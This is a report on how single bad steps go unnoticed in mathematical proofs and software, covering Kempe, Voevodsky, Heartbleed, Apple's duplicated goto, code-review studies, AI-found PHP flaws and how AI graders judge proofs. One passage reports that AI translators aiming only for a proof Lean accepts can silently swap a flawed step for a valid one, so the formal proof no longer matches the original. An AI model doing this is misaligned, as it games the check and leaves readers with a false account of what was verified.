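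| Roos, limits in abelian categories | 1961 | 2002 | Counterexample to the theorem | False as stated; true with an extra condition |
| Roby, divided powers | 1965 | 2024 | Translation into Lean | True; other proofs exist |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, AI debate | 2025 | By July 2026 | Found by authors of the revised version | Replaced by a corrected version |

Nobody found any of these errors by checking a random sample of steps, as far as the published accounts show. Heawood, Simpson and Neeman all used counterexamples. Heawood's map showed exactly where Kempe's proof broke down, but left open whether four colours are enough. The counterexamples of Simpson and Neeman each showed that a theorem was false, but not where its proof went wrong. One can check a counterexample to a theorem without reading the proof. But such a counterexample exists only if the theorem is false, so it could never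 have exposed the errors of Kempe, Wiles or Roby.

Line-by-line reading can find errors in the proofs of true theorems too, but only if the reader is thorough. Voevodsky describes another of his own mistakes, in a paper he wrote in 1992–93 on the foundations of motivic cohomology, a branch of algebraic geometry. From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, and none noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky discovered this only in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough for all the original's applications.

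Voevodsky thought the seminars had missed the flaw partly because people rarely check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Polished writing may add to their confidence. Granville (2023) observes in *Accepted proofs* that most mathematical papers with important mistakes are coherent and follow the usual rules of mathematical language. A reader who samples the faulty step may therefore still miss the flaw, as did the specialists who went through the whole of Voevodsky's paper.

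The same lecture describes a groundbreaking paper that Spencer Bloch published in this field in 1986. Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its Lemma 1.1, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. The new proof, which did not become public until 1993, replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex argument.

Translating a proof into a formal language requires dealing with every step, including those a trusting reader would skip. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a large collection of research papers that its AI had translated into Lean. Zeilberger (2026) reports that the translation of one of his papers exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and supplied an easy fix. The lemma was true, and the referees missed the error, probably because they believed the lemma and read the passage a little too quickly. Zeilberger thinks he would have caught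 the error himself if he had formalised the results from the start.

But the computer checks only the translation, and a translator can replace a bad step with a good one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that AI systems can easily do this when their only goal is to produce a proof that Lean accepts. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Roby's error might never have been noticed if the translator had quietly replaced it with the correct isomorphism.

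AI systems can also find errors by reading papers in their ordinary form. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia caught an error that cryptography experts had missed.

### What famous errors cannot show

The six cases show that one bad step can ruin a proof and go unnoticed for decades. They are little evidence of how often this happens, because the number of undiscovered errors cannot be inferred from the known ones. Errors are also more likely to be found in proofs that get more attention. Thousands of people cared whether Wiles was right, whereas a false lemma in an obscure paper may never have a second careful reader.

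The delays are misleading for a similar reason. Roby's error took 59 years to emerge. If an error in a 2015 paper takes as long, it won't appear on any list until 2074. Lists of recent errors therefore contain mostly those that were found quickly, which makes errors look easier to find than they are.

The cases also can't show how many flawed proofs have only a single flaw. Proofs with many errors are easier to reject, so they are less likely to be accepted and become famous. Anthropic notes that a prize announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, and hardly anyone remembers them. If most wrong proofs are more like those attempts than like Wiles's, a spot-check could still be useful for rejecting bad work.

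Bernstein's list is broader. He compiled it because he thought Wikipedia's list of flawed proofs relied too heavily on old examples and could suggest that the problem had disappeared. His entries run up to October 2026, when the company Axiom Math published counterexamples to more than 30 claims about the classification of finite simple groups. The list includes theorems from leading journals that their authors had to withdraw. In 2007, Semyon Alesker retracted one that *Annals of Mathematics* had published in 1999, and wrote that nobody knew whether it was true. Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann retracted another in 2003, nine years after it appeared in *Inventiones Mathematicae*.

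Some of the errors on the list had practical consequences. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a security proof for OCB2, an encryption method that later became an international standard. The proof gave people a reason to trust the method, but in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu pointed out an error in it and presented practical attacks, which showed that the theorem itself was false.

Bernstein says his list is not comprehensive, and it is not a random sample either. One entry comes closer to measuring an error rate. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, and judged that Bergman had found an error in exactly a third of the papers. Lamport counted any incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author had believed to be correct, so many of the errors may have been easy to repair.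 But the figure leaves out any errors Bergman missed, and it covers only papers that he, an unusually careful reader, happened to review.

Large collections of AI-written or AI-translated mathematics may eventually give better estimates. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November it had retracted three because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. The retracted papers were 0.4% of the total, but readers had had only a few weeks to look for mistakes.

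Google DeepMind's collection is much larger. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), puts it at about 28,000 papers and reports that 1,109 of the records, or roughly 4%, mark a key claim as refuted. The project warns that this doesn't prove the original paper wrong. AI agents reviewed the translations, and according to the records, nobody had yet contacted the papers' authors. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* adds that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the original ones. Until they do, nobody can say how many of the 1,109 marks reflect mistakes by mathematicians rather than mistakes in translation.

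## One-line software faults that passed code review

Software provides more evidence of how readers miss a single bad line, because many projects keep a public record of who wrote and approved each change. In code review, a programmer shows a proposed change to a colleague, who reads it and approves it or asks for corrections. The colleague typically sees only the new lines and a few old ones around them. A reviewer should still read every new line, so a spot-check would probably also miss any fault that the reviewer missed.

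Anyone who calls a program safe relies on an argument. For example, the claim that strangers can't read a server's memory holds only if every instruction that copies data stays within the right region of memory. The argument for this claim has steps such as "this copy is safe because the program has already checked the length", and it fails if any of them is false.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. On 7 April 2014, OpenSSL (2014) announced that a missing check could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of a computer's memory to whoever was connected to it. The fault, Heartbleed, is named after the heartbeat, a feature that lets one computer test whether another is still connected by sending it a short message and getting the same content back.

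A heartbeat message starts with one byte for its type and two bytes that state the length of its content. The content follows, and then at least 16 bytes of padding. These are the lines that matter in OpenSSL's handling of such a message, slightly simplified and with new comments:

```c
hbtype = *p++;              /* read the type */
n2s(p, payload);            /* read the stated length */
pl = p;                     /* the content starts here */

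buffer = OPENSSL_malloc(1 + 2 + payload + padding);
bp = buffer;                /* make room for the reply */
*bp++ = TLS1_HB_RESPONSE;   /* write the reply's type */
s2n(payload, bp);           /* write its length */
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);    /* copy the content into it */
```

This code doesn't compare the stated length with the number of bytes that arrived. If an attacker sends one byte of content but states a length of 65,535, the last line copies 65,535 bytes, starting with the attacker's one. Almost all the others come from whatever the server has stored next in memory, which may include passwords. The server sends them all back, and the attacker can repeat the request as often as they like.

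Henson (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, entered the repair into OpenSSL's code two days before the announcement. Its central lines are:

```c
if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)
    return 0;
```

The long name on the right is the number of bytes received. The program now discards a message if its type, length field, stated content and padding add up to more than that number.

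Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, wrote the original code. Stephen Henson, who later committed the fix, reviewed it, and it became part of OpenSSL on New Year's Eve 2011. The fault remained for about 27 months. nk497, in *Heartbleed Coder*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, quotes Seggelmann as telling an Australian newspaper that he "missed validating a variable containing a length", and adds that the reviewer missed it too. Seggelmann also helped write the heartbeat's official specification, which requires programs to discard a message whose stated length is too large, so he presumably knew the rule and forgot to apply it. The faulty versions spread partly because developers were given good advice. According to *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), security professionals had been urging them to adopt newer encryption standards, and these were the versions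 that supported those standards.

A reader who sampled any one of the original lines would have found nothing wrong with it by itself. The line that makes room for the reply might even have been reassuring, because it adds up the sizes correctly and so ensures that the copy fits. The fault is in how the program reads from memory to make the copy. To see it, the reader had to ask where the number in `payload` came from, realise that a stranger had chosen it, and notice that no line checked it. Sampling lines could not pick out the fault because it was a missing check, like an entry missing from a company's accounts.

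A test could have caught Heartbleed by sending a heartbeat with a false length and confirming that the server didn't answer. OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407*, a wiki page about the fault, lists a test suite of this kind that the programmer Mike Bland wrote afterwards. Automatic tools might also have found the fault. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for failures. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck combined a fuzzer with a tool that stops a program when it reads memory it shouldn't, and found Heartbleed within about six hours.

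Two groups discovered the fault independently in 2014. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it while improving its own testing software. Neel Mehta of Google, whom OpenSSL credits with the discovery, later said he had been going through the code line by line.

### Apple's duplicated line

A few weeks before Heartbleed, in February 2014, Apple repaired a fault in the software that its phones and computers used for secure connections. When a phone connects to a secure website, the site sends some numbers for setting up the encryption, along with a digital signature that proves they came from the site. The phone must check the signature. If it doesn't, anyone who controls the network in between can pose as the site and read everything. Part of Apple's code for the check looked like this:

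```c
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &serverRandom)) != 0)
    goto fail;
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.final(&hashCtx, &hashOut)) != 0)
    goto fail;

err = sslRawVerify(...);    /* check the signature */
...
fail:
    ...
    return err;
```

Each `if` line carries out part of a calculation and stores the result in `err`, where zero means success. If the result isn't zero, `goto fail` jumps to the end. In C, an `if` without braces controls only the one statement after it, so the second of the two adjacent `goto fail` lines runs every time, despite its indentation. The program then skips the signature check and, because the preceding calculation left `err` at zero, reports success.

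The extra line was in iOS 6, which came out in September 2012, so it went unfixed for about 17 months. In its public notice, Apple did not explain how the line got there or whether anyone had reviewed it. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who later helped prepare the fix for Heartbleed, wrote at the time that he believed his colleagues would have caught such a mistake in review.

He may well be right, because this fault is much easier to recognise than Heartbleed. A C programmer needs to see only the duplicated line and the two above it. The other `if` statements and the signature check itself are all correct, so a reader who checked any of them would have found nothing wrong. The main difficulty for a spot-checker is landing on the right line, whereas a reader could land on Heartbleed's copying line and still approve it.

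Langley found that neither GCC nor Clang, two widely used compilers, warned about the line even with their standard set of warnings switched on. Clang had a separate optional warning for code that can never run, and in 2016 GCC gained a warning for misleading indentation, which catches exactly this mistake. A test that gave the phone a bad signature could also have caught it. Langley thought such a test would be difficult to write because the check comes so late in the connection process, but Bland argued in *ACM Queue* that a small rearrangement of the code would have made it easy. Even a test with a good signature would have helped if someone had recorded which lines it ran, because the signature check would have been missing from the list.

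### Experiments with code reviewers

Famous faults, like famous errors in proofs, are a biased sample because nobody hears about the ones that reviewers caught. Experiments avoid this problem by giving reviewers code that the researchers already know contains vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit.

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to look for security problems in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better at the task. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

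These developers knew they were looking for security problems. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested reviewers who didn't know. They asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review code that failed to check its input properly, a fault in the same broad family as Heartbleed. Participants found the vulnerability more often when the code made a possible attack visible. The researchers then told those who had missed it that a vulnerability was there, and many found it on a second look, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still did not.

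*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study with 150 participants, measured the effect of instructions on reviewers. Asking them to pay attention to security raised the probability of finding a vulnerability an estimated eightfold. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the faults in the code. The reviewers apparently knew enough to find many of the vulnerabilities but didn't think to look for them.

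In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a language model's review. Experts who had the model's review accepted most of its objections and concentrated on the places it had pointed to instead of searching elsewhere. They found more minor problems than experts working alone, but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. Models have improved much since then, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can find. But a reader who relies on a better model's list of objections might still neglect whatever the model missed.

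Participants in all these experiments had an easier task than real reviewers in that they were given a short piece of code that certainly contained a vulnerability, whereas most real changes contain none. But their task was also harder, because they didn't know the program and had less at stake than someone responsible for it. The exact percentages therefore may not carry over to a project like OpenSSL. The effect of instructions is more likely to carry over, since it is large and comes from comparing similar people on the same task.

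### Two PHP flaws found with AI

PHP, a programming language, runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, now widely known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either flaw let an attacker run their own code on a web server without logging in.

The two flaws are more complicated than a missing or duplicated line. PHP limits the memory each request to a website can use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), if a request reached this limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. In the second flaw, PHP could continue using memory that belonged to an earlier request after a fatal error at the wrong point.

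*A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that reported the first problem in 2026, traces it to a 2020 bug report about very long variables that could exhaust the memory and leave temporary files behind, which seemed harmless. In 2024 a developer who was fixing an issue from an outside firm's audit of PHP saw the first signs of the danger. The security team suspected that an attack might be possible, but nobody could find one. Each proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software, and because the team worked by consensus, the repair stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

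In early 2026 a partner organisation helped the Foundation scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Calif started its own audit on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme to find and fix faults in free software. It didn't expect to find anything critical, because it believed every major AI laboratory had already audited PHP extensively. Within days it found the first pieces of an attack. Calif attributes this to "asking the right questions", which came from a similar flaw that its researcher Stefan Esser had discovered in 2004. Calif reported the problem on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security firm Wiz reported it on 24 August. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

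An AI model can read every line of a large program, as many times as the budget allows. This removes the main weakness of a spot-check, but the model must still recognise the fault. Memory management is so central to PHP that the earlier AI audits had probably covered the faulty code without flagging it. Calif's account suggests that asking the right question made the difference, as it did for the human reviewers in *Less is More*. But better models may have mattered just as much, since three teams reported the problem within two weeks of one another after it had gone unresolved for years.

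Machine reading also produces many reports for people to check. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Duplicates can describe real faults, so these figures don't give an exact rate of false alarms, but each report took someone's time. AI helps the team group and test the reports, and a person makes every decision. In OpenAI's own programme, security engineers review what the models find before it reaches the software's maintainers.

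Repairs also take time. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in June that its models were finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them. The PHP team made the first flaw its top priority on 11 August but took 71 days to release a repair. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the repair, partly because PHP's developers no longer support the older versions.

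Even with this much attention, the audits didn't find every flaw before the release. Five days later, Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reported a related flaw that attackers could exploit only with an unlikely combination of settings. In late November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another, which arises when PHP is interrupted while overwriting a visitor's session data and could again let an attacker run code on the server.

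### How far programs resemble arguments

Programmers can find faults in ways that readers of prose cannot. Compilers reject a program with a misspelt variable or a missing bracket, so many kinds of slip never reach the reviewer. Programmers can also use a language such as Lean to prove that code has a certain property, although Lean's checker is itself a program and has had a fault. Most importantly, they can run the code. A fuzzer samples at random, as a spot-checker does, but it samples inputs instead of lines. It can try millions of inputs, and a computer can recognise a crash or a read of forbidden memory without anyone's judgement.

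Some arguments can be tested much as software can, by running them on an example. Substituting 1 for a and b in the proof that 1 = 2 immediately shows where the equations stop being true. But nobody can run a legal opinion or a history of the causes of a war like a program, so a wrong step in one won't cause a crash.

Running the code can also miss such faults. Apple's fault never caused a crash, and phones behaved correctly when connecting to genuine websites, which send valid signatures. Normal heartbeat messages state their true length, so they didn't expose the other fault either. To find these faults, a tester had to try an invalid signature or a false length and know the correct response, perhaps by comparing several independent versions of the program. Tests of Kempe's method could miss its fault in the same way, because it fails only on certain awkward maps.

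Code is more fragile than prose because a computer carries out each line exactly as written, while human readers make allowances. Readers can ignore a sentence that appears twice in an essay, but one short line duplicated in Apple's code switched off a security check for millions of people. Examples from software therefore probably lead us to overestimate how often a small slip ruins an ordinary argument. They are a better guide to omissions like the one behind Heartbleed, because human readers easily overlook a missing condition.

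A fault in code may also do no harm until someone looks for it. Servers with Heartbleed delivered web pages normally for two years. After the PHP flaws became public, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Attackers broke into a researcher's decoy servers, but as of 26 October there was still no sign of large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. The question is hard to answer because the rush to repair servers may have prevented large-scale attacks.

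An argument with a fatal flaw fails to support its conclusion from the day it appears, even if no one looks for the flaw. But the practical harm may come later, or never if the conclusion happens to be true, as Kempe's was.

Someone who finds a fault in a program can often settle how serious it is by attacking the program. Cloudflare at first doubted that Heartbleed could expose a server's secret key, so it put a vulnerable server online and invited people to extract the key, which they did the same day. PHP's developers spent months weighing a danger that nobody could demonstrate, then gave it their full attention once Calif had a working attack. A critic who thinks an analyst has misjudged a rival government's intentions can't offer such a demonstration, and the analyst can simply disagree.

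## Why informal steps have no fixed standard of validity

A computer can settle a disagreement about a step in a formal proof by applying a rule, but informal arguments have no such rule. Readers usually accept an informal step if someone with suitable training could fill in the reasoning it leaves out, and people with that training sometimes disagree about whether this can be done. This complicates random sampling, because the chance of finding a flawed step depends on how many steps are flawed, and two competent readers may disagree on that number.

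### Rules and readers

Granville explains that people set up a formal system by choosing an alphabet of symbols, rules for writing meaningful sentences, axioms, and rules for deducing further sentences. They must also be able to decide in a finite time whether a proof is correct. Some systems have only one rule of deduction: from A and "if A then B", infer B. A program can check such a step by comparing strings of symbols. It accepts B if both A and "if A then B" appear among the earlier lines, whatever A and B mean. Mathematicians may disagree about which axioms to adopt, but once they have chosen, the verdict on a step is the same whoever checks it.

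Ordinary proofs are much less explicit. Alama and Kahle's *Checking proofs* reproduces a textbook proof that √2 is not a fraction. The proof supposes that √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b with no common factor, so that a² = 2b². It continues, "Hence a² is even, and therefore a is even." Writing a as 2c then gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a and b have no common factor.

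The textbook doesn't explain why a must be even if a² is. The reason is that any odd number has the form 2m + 1, and its square, 4m² + 4m + 1, is also odd. A formal proof has to include this reasoning or cite an earlier proof of it, but most readers of the textbook don't need it. Alama and Kahle remark that computer-checkable proofs of this theorem spell out so many details that human readers find them hard to accept as proofs.

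### A sequence that clearly converges

Suppose a textbook defines a sequence by a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = √(2 + aₙ), and adds, without proof, "Clearly the sequence converges." The first four terms are about 1, 1.732, 1.932 and 1.983. A sequence converges if its terms get as close as you like to some fixed number and stay there. Here the number is 2, and a reader can prove it from the equation

2 − aₙ₊₁ = (2 − aₙ)/(2 + aₙ₊₁)

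Since aₙ₊₁ is positive, the right side is less than half of 2 − aₙ. Each term is therefore less than half as far from 2 as the term before it, and the distance shrinks to zero.

A professional analyst would find this argument, or another one, within a minute and accept the sentence. A student who has just learnt the definition of convergence may not find any argument, and could fairly complain that the author has proved nothing. An engineer might calculate ten terms and be satisfied. An examiner who had asked for a proof of convergence would give the sentence no marks, even though it is true. None of them is mistaken, because they have different training, work in different fields and want the sentence for different purposes.

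The word "clearly" doesn't help a checker judge whether a step is valid. The sums 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on eventually exceed any number, but they grow so slowly that the first million terms add up to only about 14.4. A beginner might well write that the sums clearly converge, because each increase is smaller than the last.

Weber (2015) compares the concept of a proof with that of a mother. The same woman usually gives birth to a child, contributes its genes and brings it up, but different women can fill these roles. Similarly, a typical proof is convincing, deductive, accepted by other mathematicians, and clear enough for a reader to fill in what is missing. Two people who agree about all the typical cases may still disagree about an argument that has only some of these features.

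### Does an informal proof stand for a formal one?

Many philosophers and mathematicians think that a fixed standard lies behind these varying verdicts. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) defines the standard view as the claim that a proof is rigorous if and only if someone can routinely translate it into a formal proof. Hamami calls this view almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians.

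Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, describe several versions of the view that ties informal proofs to formal derivations, then argue against all of them. Jody Azzouni holds that an ordinary proof indicates that a formal derivation exists, without necessarily encoding it. He thinks this explains why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct. Jeremy Avigad holds that a correct proof can become a formal derivation "with enough work", whether or not mathematicians think of it in those terms. He then has to explain how people meet this standard. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, a reply to Avigad, describes his answer as a set of strategies for writing rigorous informal proofs even though the matching derivations are enormously long.

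If the standard view is right, "clearly the sequence converges" is correct or incorrect regardless of who reads it, and a checker can in principle settle the matter by finding a formal derivation. But the existence of a derivation is too weak a test. Fermat's Last Theorem has one, so a "proof" that read only "clearly, the theorem holds" would pass. Hamami's condition that the translation into a derivation be routine excludes this case, but what is routine for a specialist may be impossible for a student. Supporters of the view also disagree about whether translation is routine, since some regard it as a creative act. The standard view therefore determines whether a claim follows from the axioms, but not how much of the derivation an author may leave out.

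Critics of the standard view argue that informal proofs depend on their content and on the practices of mathematicians. Yehuda Rav thought that an oracle able to rule on the truth of any mathematical statement would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while searching for proofs. He also argued that formalising a proof breaks its link with the groups or surfaces it is about and leaves only symbols and rules. Brendan Larvor presented Avigad with a dilemma. If an informal proof is just a string of symbols, it is a poor version of a formal proof, and the standard view is trivial. If it has content, a formal proof may fail to capture some of what it accomplishes.

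The topologist William Thurston wrote that getting a computer program to work at all takes a standard of correctness and completeness "a couple of orders of magnitude higher" than the one mathematicians apply to proofs. A user of the proof language Lean posted the passage to the Zulip Chat Archive (2019) and worried that, if so, mathematical results were much less trustworthy than he had expected. That doesn't quite follow, because Thurston was writing about completeness as well as correctness, and a proof can leave out a great deal and still be right.

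If the critics are right, someone checking a single step needs to understand the objects it is about and know which methods work on them. The written argument contains very little of this knowledge. *Rigour and proof* therefore explains validity by looking at how people learn to read and write valid proofs. A reader who has not learnt to do so in the relevant field may be unable to judge a step even when given all its stated premises. If so, the step lacks local validity for that reader.

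Computer-checked proofs of many major theorems are evidence that mathematicians' proofs can generally be formalised. Alama and Kahle cite them in support of Azzouni, but concede that these proofs don't show he is right. Weatherall and Wolfson have another explanation for why proofs can be formalised. They say logicians designed formal systems to capture the arguments mathematicians already accepted. In *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, Tanswell (2024) thinks that several models of informal proof each explain different features of rigour well. A spot-checker perhaps doesn't need to settle this dispute, because none of these positions gives a rule for how much reasoning an author may omit.

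### Reasoning that nobody has filled in

A gap is reasoning left out of an informal proof. Mathematicians often defend gaps by saying that any knowledgeable reader could fill them. But Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that the philosopher Don Fallis denied that this accounts for every gap, arguing that neither the author nor any reader has ever filled some of them. Anyone who approves such a step must be relying on something other than the missing reasoning, such as experience with similar steps or trust in the author. A spot-checker who insisted on seeing the reasoning might have to do original research. For example, the repair of Bloch's paper replaced one paragraph with 30 pages.

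Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about refereeing for *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) and found that refereeing practices keep certain kinds of intentional gap rare in published work. But Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters, found that people involved in peer review sometimes disagree about whether an argument has substantial gaps, and hence about whether it is a proof. A spot-checker from outside the field would have to know its customs to tell an acceptable gap from a fatal flaw.

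Mathematicians also differ in what they do when they are unsure of a step. In a 2008 study that Weber and colleagues describe, eight mathematicians judged up to eight arguments each, and on 77 occasions one of them was unsure whether an assertion was correct. They proved the assertion in 15 of these cases, sketched an informal argument without working out the details in 33, and tried examples, sometimes just one, in 19. In a later survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 43% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to check a doubtful statement with a few well-chosen examples and then read on, while 28% disagreed. Two referees who both report checking a step may therefore have done very different amounts of work.

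### How far mathematicians agree

The clearest evidence of disagreement comes from Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm of x plus a constant, and told them that its author had submitted it to the *Mathematical Gazette*, an expository journal.

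The argument exchanged a limit and an integral, which assumes that integrating a family of functions and then taking the limit gives the same result as taking the limit first. This isn't true in general. For example, if a function equals n between 0 and 1/n and zero everywhere else, the area under it is 1 for every n. But at any fixed point to the right of 0, the function becomes zero once n is large enough, so the area under the limit is 0. The exchange is correct for the functions in the calculus argument, but the author had not explained why.

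Of the 109 mathematicians, 29 (27%) judged the argument valid and 80 (73%) invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident. At these rates, two participants chosen at random would disagree about 39% of the time.

Some of those who accepted the argument might have overlooked the exchange. To find out, the researchers told the participants that a mathematician had objected to the exchange, and asked whether the objection was reasonable and whether it made the argument invalid. More than 80% thought the objection was reasonable. Yet 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said the objection didn't make it invalid, and so did 24% of those who had rejected the argument. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity.

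Two smaller studies had already provided some evidence of this. They used two student exercises in number theory from the mathematicians Annie and John Selden, who considered one, "the real thing", plainly valid and the other, "the gap", invalid. Weber showed both to eight mathematicians in the 2008 study, and Inglis and Alcock showed them to another 12 in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*. Only 14 of the 20 judged "the real thing" valid, and only 12 judged "the gap" invalid. Professors also disagree when they grade proofs. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), they agreed that logical correctness and clarity were among the most important qualities of a proof, but their scores differed by at least three points for most of the seven student proofs they graded.

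A later study found more agreement. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The participants strongly agreed that the typical arguments, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. They disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that many colleagues might disagree with them.

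These results are compatible. The calculus argument uses ordinary symbols, but it contains a kind of gap that applied and pure mathematicians treat differently. Weber and Czocher give good reason to expect agreement on most steps, and the calculus result doesn't imply that a quarter of mathematicians would disagree with the rest about a typical step. But when an argument depends on every step, one disputed step leaves the whole argument in dispute, and a long argument has many steps where a dispute could arise.

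### Standards for AI graders

People who use AI models to grade proofs have to tell them how much the proofs may leave out. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, November 2025) includes several sets of instructions for such models. The main set comes from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of AI-written proofs with human verdicts. Under this rubric, a proof counts as correct if it would earn at least five points out of seven in ordinary marking. It may skip a short computation but not an algebra-heavy one, and it may contain small, easily fixed calculation mistakes. It may cite any theorem that has a Wikipedia article, but not an obscure one that a grader couldn't immediately find online.

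The Wikipedia rule is arbitrary, since a step could change from unacceptable to acceptable when somebody writes an article. But it is useful because it lets every grader give the same answer to a question that mathematicians answer differently. Other parts of the rubric need judgement. Graders deduct a point for a skipped step that "follows without much reasoning", but they mark the whole proof incorrect if a step is called trivial and isn't immediately obvious. They could disagree about which of these rules covers "clearly the sequence converges". The human graders of the Open Proof Corpus gave the right verdict an estimated 90.4% of the time.

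A model's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. Mahdavi and colleagues had the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge 204 competition proofs under this rubric and under Huang and Yang's stricter instructions, which require rigorous justification for every step. The table compares the model's verdicts with those of human graders.

| Instructions | Correct proofs that the model accepted | Accepted proofs that were correct |
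|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus rubric | 99% | 46% |
| Huang and Yang's instructions | 45% | 94% |

The same model, reading the same proofs, rejected more than half of the correct ones under one set of instructions and almost none under the other. The standard doesn't explain all of this difference, because the model also makes mistakes in applying it.

Judging steps one at a time also made the model stricter. On 429 other proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues had it divide each proof into steps, judge each step separately with the whole proof in view, and accept the proof only if every step passed. It accepted 36% of the correct proofs this way, but 79% when it judged each proof as a whole. Occasional objections to acceptable steps could explain the drop. A grader that objects to 5% of acceptable steps, independently of one another, will accept a correct 20-step proof only 36% of the time. A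 person who reads the whole proof may forgive an omission after seeing that nothing important depends on it.

### Steps that are only probable

Outside mathematics, many steps hold only by default, so people may rely on them until they learn of an exception. Suppose a charge on cars entering one city's centre reduced traffic there, and an analyst infers that a similar charge would reduce traffic in a second city. The inference is reasonable until the analyst learns that nearly all drivers in the second city would be exempt. The premise about the first city is still true, but it no longer supports the conclusion.

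Adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid, so a reader can check a deductive step without considering what else might be true. To judge a default step, however, a reader has to consider everything relevant that they know, and another reader may know of an exception. A default step therefore can't have local validity, however clearly the analyst states its premises.

Mathematicians deal with probable steps too. They may believe a general claim because a computer has confirmed it in many cases, even though this can go badly wrong. For example, the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a perfect square holds for every positive whole number n up to 10²⁵ but is false in general. Weber and colleagues asked 97 mathematicians whether a large number of examples had ever convinced them of a claim in their own work, and 26 said yes.

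The same 97 people had just taken part in an experiment on how much support such evidence gives. All read an argument that no term of a certain sequence is a perfect square. One group of 48 learnt that a computer had found no squares among the first 10,000 terms, and they rated the argument's persuasiveness at 16 out of 100 on average. The other 49 learnt that each of those terms leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 4, which no perfect square does, and their average rating was 44. The second group had better evidence, because most numbers aren't squares, while a run of 10,000 such remainders is unlikely to be a coincidence. But ratings in that group ranged from 0 to 100, even though everyone in it had read the same text.

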